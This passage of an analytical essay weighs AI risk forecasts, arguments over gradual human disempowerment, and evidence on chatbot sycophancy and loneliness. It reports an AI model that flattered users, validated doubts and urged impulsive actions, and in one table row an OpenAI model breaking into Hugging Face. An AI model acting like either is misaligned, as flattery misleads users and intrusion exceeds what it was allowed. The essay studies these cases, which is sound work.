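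They propose a "governance-first" approach, in which governments or the people affected would monitor AI systems in use, deliberate about which effects matter and hold someone accountable. Taxonomies would be one input to this process. They leave the practical details to others.

Their criticism of the lists is convincing, but their remedy, monitoring a system in use, comes too late for irreversible harm. The care home's residents would also need some idea of what to look for, and a list could give them one. Critch and Russell attach a story to each type of risk in their accountability taxonomy, which shows that a classification can at least describe how harm might come about.

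### What 272 experts predicted

The MIT repository contains no probabilities. Saeri, Graham and colleagues tried to supply them in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), using a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts see each other's anonymous answers and may revise their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three monthly rounds from September to November 2025.

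The experts judged the repository's 24 subdomains, but each rated severity only for the risks they claimed to know about. The number with relevant expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points across five levels of severity to show how bad the harm might be by September 2030. For example, an expert might put 10 points on negligible harm, 20 on minor, 30 on substantial, 25 on severe and 15 on catastrophic. If the levels are numbered from 1 to 5, that expert's expected severity is 3.15.

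The experts did this for two scenarios. Under business as usual, organisations and governments continue what they already do without adding measures against AI risks. Under pragmatic mitigations, they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept that description short and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm. These are the thresholds for three of them:

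| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities or limited misinformation |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression, undermining of institutions |
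| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of institutions and authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The next table shows the five risks with the highest expected severity, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

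| Risk | Expected severity | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | Catastrophe by 2030, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% [16.9–26.4] | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% [12.0–21.6] | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% [15.1–27.5] | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% [12.1–24.8] | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% [8.9–18.1] | 5–10% |

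With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: the three in the table at 11% or 12%, plus environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). No risk fell below 5%.

Saeri and colleagues calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the experts' answers and measuring how much the average varies. A narrow interval would mean that a similar group of experts would probably give a similar average, but the experts could still be wrong.

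The intervals also make the count of 18 less certain. The interval for false information extends below 10%, so a slightly different panel might have put that risk below the threshold. The count of five with mitigations is probably also sensitive to small changes, since all five averages are within about two points of 10%.

An average can also hide a split. If eight experts say 5% and two say 80%, the average is 20%, though none of them gave that figure. The averages here may hide a similar split, because Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

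The experts agreed more about who is exposed. They rated AI users, and people affected by AI whether or not they use it, as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk. They gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. This supports Proton's complaint about Altman's trade-off, that the people who would suffer the harms are not those who decide to accept them. One expert objected to the role given to governments, comparing holding regulators responsible for AI-enabled fraud to holding judges responsible for crime.

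### Why nobody can add up the 18 risks

If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and the risks were independent, the chance of avoiding all 18 catastrophes would be 0.9^18, or about 15%. The chance of at least one would therefore be about 85%.

But the risks aren't independent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that governments fail to control AI at all, and that in this case each of the 18 risks has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. If governments do keep control, suppose none of the risks causes one. Each risk still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is only about 20%, because catastrophes happen only if governments fail to control AI.

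Some of the 18 risks may cover the same catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". These two risks have the highest probabilities in the study, and a single pandemic could account for much of both.

Other headings describe causes of harm more than harms. One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to other harms, such as unsafe deployment. Another gave lack of transparency a low score because the harms it causes already appear under other headings. Both approaches are reasonable, but adding the two answers together counts some harms twice and leaves others out.

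The published averages are therefore consistent with a chance of at least one catastrophe anywhere from 21.5%, the figure for the most likely one, to nearly 100%. Saeri and colleagues say that they did not assess this probability and that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated. They also warn against inferring from the 18 figures that at least one catastrophe is likely.

### What the experts counted as a catastrophe

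The financial threshold for a "catastrophe" is $100 billion, about a third of 1% of what the American economy produces in a year, although the word suggests something like a world war. The scale equates this loss with a million deaths, which implies $100,000 per death. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At $10 million per death, a million deaths would be equivalent to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold.

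The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) pairs dollar damage and deaths very differently. It counts an event as major if it causes $100 billion in damage or at least 50 deaths, which implies $2 billion per death. Either threshold is legitimate, since people can group harms however they like, but a reader who hears only "a 20% chance of catastrophe" will probably picture the million deaths.

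The financial threshold may have been the easiest for experts to imagine reaching. The Forecasting Research Institute cites FBI figures showing nearly $21 billion in reported losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. At that rate, losses would total about $105 billion over five years, enough to qualify as a catastrophe if AI were responsible for all of them. At least one expert in the Delphi study seems to have reasoned this way, writing that AI-enabled scams already exceed a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year.

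Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold for "catastrophic" harm at $10 billion. They raised it after a trial with six experts, because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The increase left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". One participant asked which level to choose in such a case.

The scale also doesn't specify whether to subtract benefits from harms. The same participant imagined a million software engineers, each earning $100,000, losing their jobs to AI and spending a year out of work. Their combined loss of $100 billion would count as catastrophic on this scale, even if everyone else were better off and the engineers then found good jobs.

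The scale also lacks a baseline to compare the harm with, which researchers would choose before starting a drug trial. Another expert described a formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. Dozens or hundreds may die each year as a result. But the realistic alternative could be an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance doesn't cover, so some of them might have died anyway. The expert asked whether "harm" meant the total or only the difference from a world without the AI system.

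Harm to democracy is even harder to score. Accountants can estimate financial losses and governments record deaths, but no institution decides when global democracy has collapsed. "Authoritarian lock-in" presumably means a regime that nobody can remove, and nobody could establish in 2030 that a regime will last. Each expert had to decide what the phrase meant, so even a very good forecaster could not later show that their answer was right.

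The lower levels are strange too, since election interference and widespread misinformation count as "minor", the same level as a loss of $10,000. Saeri and colleagues concede that the levels may not match across kinds of harm, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

All this particularly affects dependence on chatbots. None of the ten kinds of harm is a loss of judgement, friendship or independence, so an expert who worries about these has to express them as deaths, lost money or violated rights that occur within five years. Overreliance ranked 20th of the 24 risks by severity, but eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most.

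The two rankings came from different groups, since only those who claimed expertise rated severity, and the experts may have had other reasons for their choices. But one expert who chose overreliance wrote that it develops silently and becomes very hard to reverse once institutions depend on it. This resembles Altman's account of an accidental takeover, and the severity scale was poorly suited to rating this kind of harm.

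### How far to trust the panel

The experts specialise in AI risk, and people who think AI is mostly harmless are less likely to choose that specialty. Some volunteered through a public form. Only 20% of the people the researchers invited directly or through colleagues took part, and those who worry more may have been keener to answer. Of those who gave a region, 79% came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these problems, and add that in long-range forecasting studies, specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasts do.

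They also warn that experts may find it easier to picture a cyberattack than a gradual social change, which could lead them to rank slow harms lower. With mitigation, the estimated probability of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell by about ten percentage points. But a risk that starts above 20% can fall further than one that starts at 10%, so the drop doesn't show that this risk is easier to reduce. The study also did not test any particular safeguard.

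In the paper, the researchers describe their percentages as summaries of what experts believe, not as real-world frequencies. A heading in the MIT AI Risk Repository's public summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, omits this caution: "18 of 24 risks have more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes". The surrounding text makes clear that this is the experts' opinion, but people often quote headings alone.

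The ranking is probably more useful than the percentages. An error that affects every risk equally, such as one caused by a panel of unusually worried people, would raise all the figures without changing their order. However, the scale gives more weight to harms that can be measured in money or deaths, and the top three risks have the same expected severity to two decimal places.

### Forecasts with narrower and broader questions

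The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public 35%.

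Here the superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts. This is consistent with the usual pattern, because 50 deaths is not an extreme outcome. One bad failure in a hospital network or a power grid could cause that many.

Both groups also gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. For experts, that implies an overall chance of about 16% by then (a quarter of 62%). The Delphi panel put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone at 21.5% by 2030, although its threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher.

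Different definitions may explain part of the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about an event, whereas the Delphi experts could count losses that build up over five years and harms that have no death toll or price. The Institute also reports medians, which a few very worried experts hardly affect, while the Delphi figures are averages. The panels also differed. Even so, the two sets of estimates are probably not both well calibrated.

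The institute also asked about a much higher threshold, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and the probabilities were much lower. If AI progress is slow, the median expert puts the chance of this by 2030 at 0.08%. If progress is rapid, so that by 2030 AI matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks, the figure is 1%. By 2100, the chances are 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress.

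These two scenarios allow a comparison between worlds with more and less capable AI, which the Delphi study did not. Experts expect reported losses from cyber-enabled crime to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Only the $24 billion difference is a forecast of what faster progress would add, since the other $46 billion includes fraud that would have happened anyway.

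The institute's question about democracy is also easier to score than "global democratic collapse". The institute asked how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index will class as authoritarian in 2040. There are now two, China and Russia. The median expert expects little change overall, but puts the chance of at least four at about 25% if AI progress is rapid. People can look up the answer, even if they disagree with how the index classes countries. They won't be able to tell from it whether AI was the cause, because democracies also fail for reasons unrelated to AI.

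The company FutureSearch asked a much broader question, whether AI will fall far enough out of alignment with human needs and goals between 2026 and 2046 to do measurable, systemic damage to society. It puts the chance at 59%. Such damage seems to be what Altman warned about.

The definition includes deliberate large-scale misuse, as well as concentration of power, damage to democracy and systems that pursue a poor substitute for what people want, so the high figure doesn't show that unintended harm is likely. FutureSearch says that this unusually broad definition helps to explain the figure. If there were a 30% chance of serious unintended harm and an independent 40% chance of serious misuse, the chance of at least one would be 58%, even though unintended harm on its own would be unlikely.

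FutureSearch cites the Forecasting Research Institute's 62% and 70% as part of its evidence, so its similar figure is not independent support for the institute's survey.

Other conditions lower the probability. The damage must be directly attributable to misalignment, and researchers, governments and international bodies must broadly agree that it happened. The answer is also "no" if AI remains "broadly beneficial". If a country became rich and healthy with the help of AI while its citizens gradually stopped making decisions for themselves, Altman's worry would have been justified, but the answer would probably still be "no".

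## The argument that societies notice and correct

The experts in the Delphi study roughly halved several of their estimates of catastrophe when they assumed that governments and companies would take practical precautions. How bad an unintended harm gets therefore depends partly on what people do once they see it, and sceptics of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis expect them to do a lot. The journalist Derek Thompson says that new technologies normally go through a period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up, as American meatpacking and coal mining did, but he doubts that AI will do the same.

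The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest version of the sceptical argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean that people and institutions shape what a technology does to society, that this takes decades, and that keeping AI under control requires no drastic measures. They still consider AI important, and put it in the same class as electricity and the internet.

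"AI as Normal Technology" argues that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, job losses, eroded trust and democratic backsliding matter far more than a takeover by a superintelligent machine, because people and companies will use AI to pursue their own interests and make existing problems worse. The paper treats these harms as extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. Its disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is therefore mainly about whether people will keep the ability to correct such harms.

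### Why slow diffusion would leave time to respond

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns a method into a usable product. Diffusion is the spread of that product as people and organisations adopt it and change their habits, and sometimes their laws, to suit it. Invention can be very fast, but most benefits and harms appear only with diffusion, which can't go faster than people and institutions change.

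Electricity is their main example. It had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little by swapping a steam engine for an electric motor. The gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines, and then hired and trained workers differently.

Diffusion is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. The health software company Epic sold a tool to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been detecting doctors' own diagnoses. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious, but caution doesn't always come before adoption, since this tool was already in use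 when the problem came to light.

Usage figures can also make diffusion look faster than it is. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor give a second example in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. Both figures are old by the standards of this field, but they still show why how many people have access to a system is a poor measure of how much it has changed their lives.

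The argument doesn't require AI progress to slow down. Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. Even an AI that improved its own design would have to wait for drug trials, safety approvals and customers. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems achieve such self-improvement.

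The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the slow diffusion and the speed limits. One reason for doubt is that the electricity example describes old factories adapting to a new technology. A company that uses AI for everything from its first day has no old habits to change. If new companies like this can undercut established ones, the economy could change as fast as the established ones go out of business. Researchers could measure, industry by industry, whether new companies can do this.

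Another weakness, more relevant to Altman's worry, is that individuals can start using AI without waiting for an organisation to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about attackers, but it is also true of a lonely person who starts asking a chatbot for advice every evening without needing anyone's approval. Their guide acknowledges that most observers were surprised by AI companions and by the delusions some users have developed while talking to chatbots that agree with everything. Slow diffusion therefore gives society less protection against widespread reliance on chatbots for private decisions than against the automation of hospitals.

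### Resilience instead of prevention

If nobody can predict which harms will appear, but most will spread slowly, it makes sense to get better at responding to harm in general. Narayanan and Kapoor call this resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which means preventing most people from getting powerful AI.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) argues that nonproliferation would delay the spread of dangerous AI capabilities by a few months at most. Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas the techniques for building AI are widely known and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. To keep dangerous capabilities scarce, a government would have to license models, restrict what researchers may publish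 and tighten these controls every time the technology improved. If the controls then failed, a society that had relied on them would have few other defences.

Kapoor and Narayanan use internet security as an example of correcting harms as they appear. Early computer worms did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and learning to issue fixes faster. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. They sometimes tried other kinds of prevention, but Kapoor and Narayanan think the results were poor. For example, the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

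That story also shows that a quick response to a supposed harm isn't always a correction, because an institution can make things worse by responding.

Most of these examples involve attackers, and it's less clear what resilience means for a harm that nobody commits. The AI as Normal Technology guide says resilience matters for diffuse risks too, and that the original essay should have made this clearer. But a company can pay someone to find a flaw in a browser because the flaw is in a definite place and the company can fix it. There is no such place to look if a country's people are gradually losing the habit of making decisions. The closest equivalent may be the kind of check Moon and Boudreaux recommend, in which organisations find out whether they could still return decisions to people.

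Slow diffusion may give a society twenty years to prepare, but it doesn't ensure that the society uses them. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves supply some of the best evidence against reading their argument optimistically. They call governments' investment in resilience underwhelming. Resilience requires new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they don't think the US federal government is good at this. Transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers have support both from people who fear superintelligence and from people who don't, but Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no concrete federal action even on these by May 2026.

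### Jedlička's critique of gradual scenarios

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a case that doesn't depend on slow diffusion. Jedlička objects that in the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh, society slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition. All the feedback in these scenarios reinforces the harm.

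For example, a company that replaces its staff with AI can lobby for weaker labour laws, which make it easier to replace more staff. But the workers who lost their jobs also vote, and if they elect a government that taxes automation, other companies have less reason to replace their staff. A forecast that includes the lobbying but not the voting will always predict a bad outcome.

The criticism is fair but a little too strong. Kulveit and colleagues do consider that the state might restrain the economy, and they give reasons to expect this to fail, but they don't compare the strength of the two loops.

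The first omission Jedlička identifies is interpretation. People respond to what they believe about a situation. For example, customers who wrongly think a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, if a company blames AI for job cuts that really came from bad management, the public may turn against AI anyway. Jedlička says less about the reverse case, in which people blame a real AI harm on immigrants or the government and so demand the wrong correction.

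People then have to organise and act on their beliefs. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička lists early AI-era equivalents, including hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data, and the American screenwriters' strike of 2023. AI also threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were. Jedlička expects the people who lose out to resist and a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the technology, to oppose them.

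Countries will also differ. The European Union has strong traditions of workers' rights and social insurance, the Chinese state keeps tight control over its companies, and the United States leaves more to the market. Jedlička thinks this makes it more likely that regions will develop differently than that humans will suffer the "global and permanent" loss of influence Kulveit and colleagues describe. Researchers could also learn from the differences. If one country kept people in charge of its welfare system and a similar country did not, a later comparison could show which had served its citizens better.

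However, several of Jedlička's mechanisms could make harm harder to correct. One is lock-in, where an early choice becomes too expensive to undo. Britain settled a dispute over the width of its railway tracks by law in 1846, and the choice lasted. A government that builds its tax system around an AI could get stuck with it in the same way. Another is attachment. Jedlička cites an experiment in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak. People who love their AI companions are unlikely to support restrictions on them. The mechanisms are good reason to doubt that history will run smoothly in one direction, but they don't show that the dampening forces will prevail. Jedlička accepts this and warns against survivorship bias, since societies that have escaped technological traps so far may have been lucky.

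### Whether the social singularity is testable

People often use "technological singularity" for a hypothetical threshold beyond which AI improves so fast that it transforms everything. Jedlička proposes a separate "social singularity", the point at which people's expectation of that threshold becomes powerful enough to redirect how AI is built, used or governed, whether or not the threshold is real. Protest or regulatory delay alone would not qualify. Fear of runaway AI could even prevent it, by leading governments to stop the research that might have produced it.

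The idea usefully reverses the normal order, in which a technology arrives and society reacts. As stated, though, it is very hard to test. Jedlička allows the response to speed AI up, slow it down or stop it, so both a revolution and the suppression of one would fit. The mechanisms may take years or decades, and a long period in which people quietly lose influence could end in a sudden revolt, so a calm decade would not be evidence for or against the idea. On a generous reading, what it predicts has already happened, since companies are building enormous data centres in expectation of much more capable AI.

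Jedlička does not claim to offer a predictive model, and asks other researchers to specify when each mechanism becomes decisive. Evidence could disprove a narrower version of the argument. Suppose campaigners who fear a future loss of human control persuade one country to bar AI from deciding welfare claims, before anyone there has reported a harm. If the argument holds, five years later that country's welfare offices will leave far fewer decisions to AI than those of similar countries without such a campaign. The prediction fails if officials follow an AI's recommendations in almost every case, because the law would then have made little difference to claimants.

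### Competition and lost leverage

Defenders of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis can reply that anyone who holds back is put at a disadvantage by competition. A bank's managers could see the danger of automating its lending and still feel compelled to do it.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that races to the bottom are an old problem that regulation has solved before. Garment factories, steamboat operators, mines and early airlines all competed by neglecting safety, because workers and customers suffered the consequences. The races ended once regulation held companies responsible for their own bad practices. In self-driving cars, they argue, safety has even been an advantage. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, leads the market, while its more aggressive rivals Cruise and Uber have given up.

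They also expect a weaker race between countries, because a country that uses unsafe AI mostly harms itself. They liken this to nuclear power, where fear of accidents at home led to a backlash, rather than to nuclear weapons, where there was an arms race.

This answer works well for accidents, but the bank that automates its lending may never have one. Its loans could be sound and its customers happy while its former employees lose income and influence. A regulator could still tax or restrict the bank, but would first have to decide that something had gone wrong. The essay also excludes military AI, where the pressure to keep up with rivals is probably strongest and where Kulveit and colleagues think human soldiers' power to refuse orders matters most.

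The other reply is that past resistance to technology is weaker evidence than it seems, because the resisters who succeeded often had leverage from doing work that nobody else could do. In 2023, Hollywood's writers won limits on the use of AI after a strike of nearly five months, which hurt the studios because they needed scripts. If an AI could write scripts that audiences liked just as much, the same strike would do the studios little harm. The Luddites lacked this leverage. Mill owners could replace them, the government sent troops, and, as Jedlička says, the direct effect of their revolt was mostly short-lived.

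Even so, people would lose their leverage gradually. They could use it early to win laws, shares in AI companies or protected roles that would outlast it. The correction would have to come before the leverage was gone.

### A version of the claim that could fail

The claim that societies notice and correct harms is as vague as Altman's warning. A testable version has to specify when a harm became visible, what counts as action and how long the correction must last.

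The starting date matters most in measuring how quickly institutions correct a harm. The first credible public report is a better starting point than the date a regulator accepts that a product is harmful, which would leave out years of denial and make institutions look quick. Action should mean a change in what a product does or what a company may do, since promising to consider the matter is easy. A correction could count as lasting if it is still in force three years later and the harm hasn't returned.

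A sceptic might predict that at least half of the AI harms first reported in 2027 will lead to such a change within two years, and that most of the changes will last. The researchers would need to choose in advance which harms to look for, perhaps from the MIT repository, and check for each one every year, because otherwise they would leave out the harms that nobody noticed.

Proponents of gradual disempowerment also expect societies to correct some harms, especially early on, so a high rate of correction wouldn't refute them. Comparing industries would be a better test. If the proponents are right, corrections should become slower and weaker in industries that have stopped needing many people, even when the harm is equally visible. Sceptics would expect little difference between industries.

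No one has run this study, but a few cases give an idea of what it might find.

| Harm or concern | When it was visible | Response | State of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated trading and the flash crash | 6 May 2010 | US regulators approved trading pauses for individual shares in June 2010 | A later version is permanent |
| A Cruise self-driving car drags a pedestrian | 2 October 2023 | California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October 2023 | Cruise's owner later closed its robotaxi business |
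| Persuasive AI models | Rated a "medium" risk by OpenAI before April 2025 | OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025 and returned to manipulation in May 2026, under new laws | OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and sets no capability tiers |
| An OpenAI model breaks into Hugging Face | By August 2026 | OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety rules | Too recent to judge |
| Weak cyber defences in hospitals, schools and power grids | Widely discussed by May 2026 | Members of Congress wrote a letter urging better coordination | No concrete federal action by 21 May 2026, according to Kapoor and Narayanan |

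The two corrections that were both fast and lasting followed incidents with an exact date and an obvious loss. The Cruise case also involved a single identifiable company, whose permits the state could suspend. OpenAI had similar advantages when it withdrew, within days, an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, because it knew which change had caused the problem and could reverse it.

The persuasion case is more mixed. OpenAI stopped checking for this danger, and European law brought the issue back about a year later. European officials had begun drafting their Code of Practice before OpenAI dropped the category, so the Code wasn't a response to that decision. The case does support Jedlička's point about differences between countries, because a rule made in Brussels can affect a company in San Francisco. But the resulting commitment is weaker than the one OpenAI makes for biological weapons.

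Hospitals and power grids are a harder case for the sceptics. The danger is easy to understand and almost nobody opposes fixing it, yet the response Kapoor and Narayanan could point to was a letter. The letter was sent only a few months ago, so a real correction may still come within two years of the first warnings.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves treat social media as the exception to their optimistic history. People have blamed recommendation algorithms for many social problems, companies competed to make their feeds more compelling, and regulators were slow to act. Investigators can usually establish whether a car was at fault in a crash, but researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds have done, so regulators have no agreed finding to act on. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. A chatbot that slowly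 changes how millions of people think and decide looks much more like social media.

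## Whether effects on individual users add up to harm to society

Researchers disagree about social media partly because its effect on each user, if there is one, is small. Small effects are hard to detect but can still matter when a product has millions of users. If 2% of employed people quit their jobs in a given month, and an advice chatbot raised that rate to 2.2% among its 10 million employed users, there would be 20,000 more resignations a month. Only one user in 500 would behave differently, so a trial with a few thousand participants would very probably miss the effect.

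### How many people a trial would need

If a trial gives the chatbot to 10,000 people and withholds it from another 10,000, the researchers should expect about 220 resignations in the first group and 200 in the second. But even if the chatbot does nothing, the gap between two groups this size typically varies by about 20 from one trial to the next, so a gap of 20 is weak evidence that the chatbot has any effect.

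Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding an effect that doesn't exist, and want an 80% chance of finding one that does. To meet the first condition, they count a gap as real only if it is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero, where the standard deviation is that typical variation of about 20. If the true effect were exactly that large, they would find it only about half the time. To find it 80% of the time, they need it to be another 0.84 standard deviations larger. The trial must therefore be big enough for the true effect to equal 2.8 standard deviations. The number of people in each group is:

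n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

In this formula p₁ and p₂ are the two quitting rates, and the part in square brackets reflects how much people's outcomes vary by chance. With rates of 0.02 and 0.022:

n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0215) / 0.000004 ≈ 80,700

A common shortcut, 16p₁(1 − p₁) / (p₂ − p₁)², gives about 78,400 people per group. Either way, the trial needs around 160,000 people in total. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed. Detecting a rise from 2% to 2.1% would require about 315,000 people in each group.

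A university team could not easily recruit 160,000 people, but a large AI company could. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and 160,000 is about 0.03% of them. But the company's product tests record ratings and usage, and even a very large number of ratings will not show that people are quitting their jobs. OpenAI's tests had this weakness in April 2025.

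### How OpenAI came to release a flattering model

OpenAI trained an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, by having the model write answers, scoring them with several reward signals and adjusting the model to write more answers like the high-scoring ones. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. The update included other changes, such as one to the model's memory, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

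Before the release, automated tests of the model's skills and behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. In a small A/B test, people who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they complained about its tone and style and didn't identify sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

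OpenAI relied on its figures over its testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call". A bigger A/B test would not have helped, because if users like agreement, testing more of them would only show that preference with greater certainty.

The update reached all users by Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

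OpenAI then promised to treat bad behaviour by a model as a reason to block a release, even when the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give its testers' impressions more weight and let volunteers try some updates early. In its first account of the incident, OpenAI admitted it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model that August. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies.

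OpenAI says the withdrawn model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, but doesn't say how many people acted on its responses. The incident is therefore strong evidence that a company can release a flattering model to hundreds of millions of people after tests that looked fine, but very weak evidence about harm to society. The flattery was also easy to notice, since it was obvious within days, and OpenAI might never have withdrawn a model that was only slightly more agreeable than the one before.

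### Loneliness and dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 adults talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or any topic they chose. Participants reported how lonely they were, how much they saw other people, how emotionally dependent they were on the chatbot and whether they used it compulsively.

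By the end of the trial, participants were on average slightly less lonely and also socialised slightly less. The trial cannot show whether the chatbot caused either change, because every participant used one. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial at several universities, found that loneliness fell over the semester even in the group without the AI tool. It fell faster in the group with the tool, whose sense of belonging also improved. An AI tool designed to improve well-being can therefore make people less lonely, but most chatbots are designed for other purposes.

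More worryingly, people in the MIT trial who spent longer with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had been at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so longer use may not have caused these differences. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may talk to the chatbot more and also feel lonelier, and adjusting for how she felt on the first day doesn't account for that. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28, so the trial can't show what happens to people who talk to a chatbot all evening.

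The comparison between voice and text should be more reliable, since the researchers assigned people to voice or text at random. They found less loneliness and dependence with voice after adjusting for time spent. People spent about six minutes a day with the expressive voice and about four with text. If an appealing voice makes people stay longer, and staying longer makes them lonelier, the adjusted result leaves out some of the harm that the voice causes.

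Averages can also hide a small group who do badly. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 4,000 users. They also used software to classify more than 3 million real conversations without anyone reading them. Most people used ChatGPT in neutral or practical ways, while a small number accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Suppose one user in a thousand becomes badly dependent and the rest don't change. A trial with 981 participants would include about one such person, but among 500 million users there would be 500,000.

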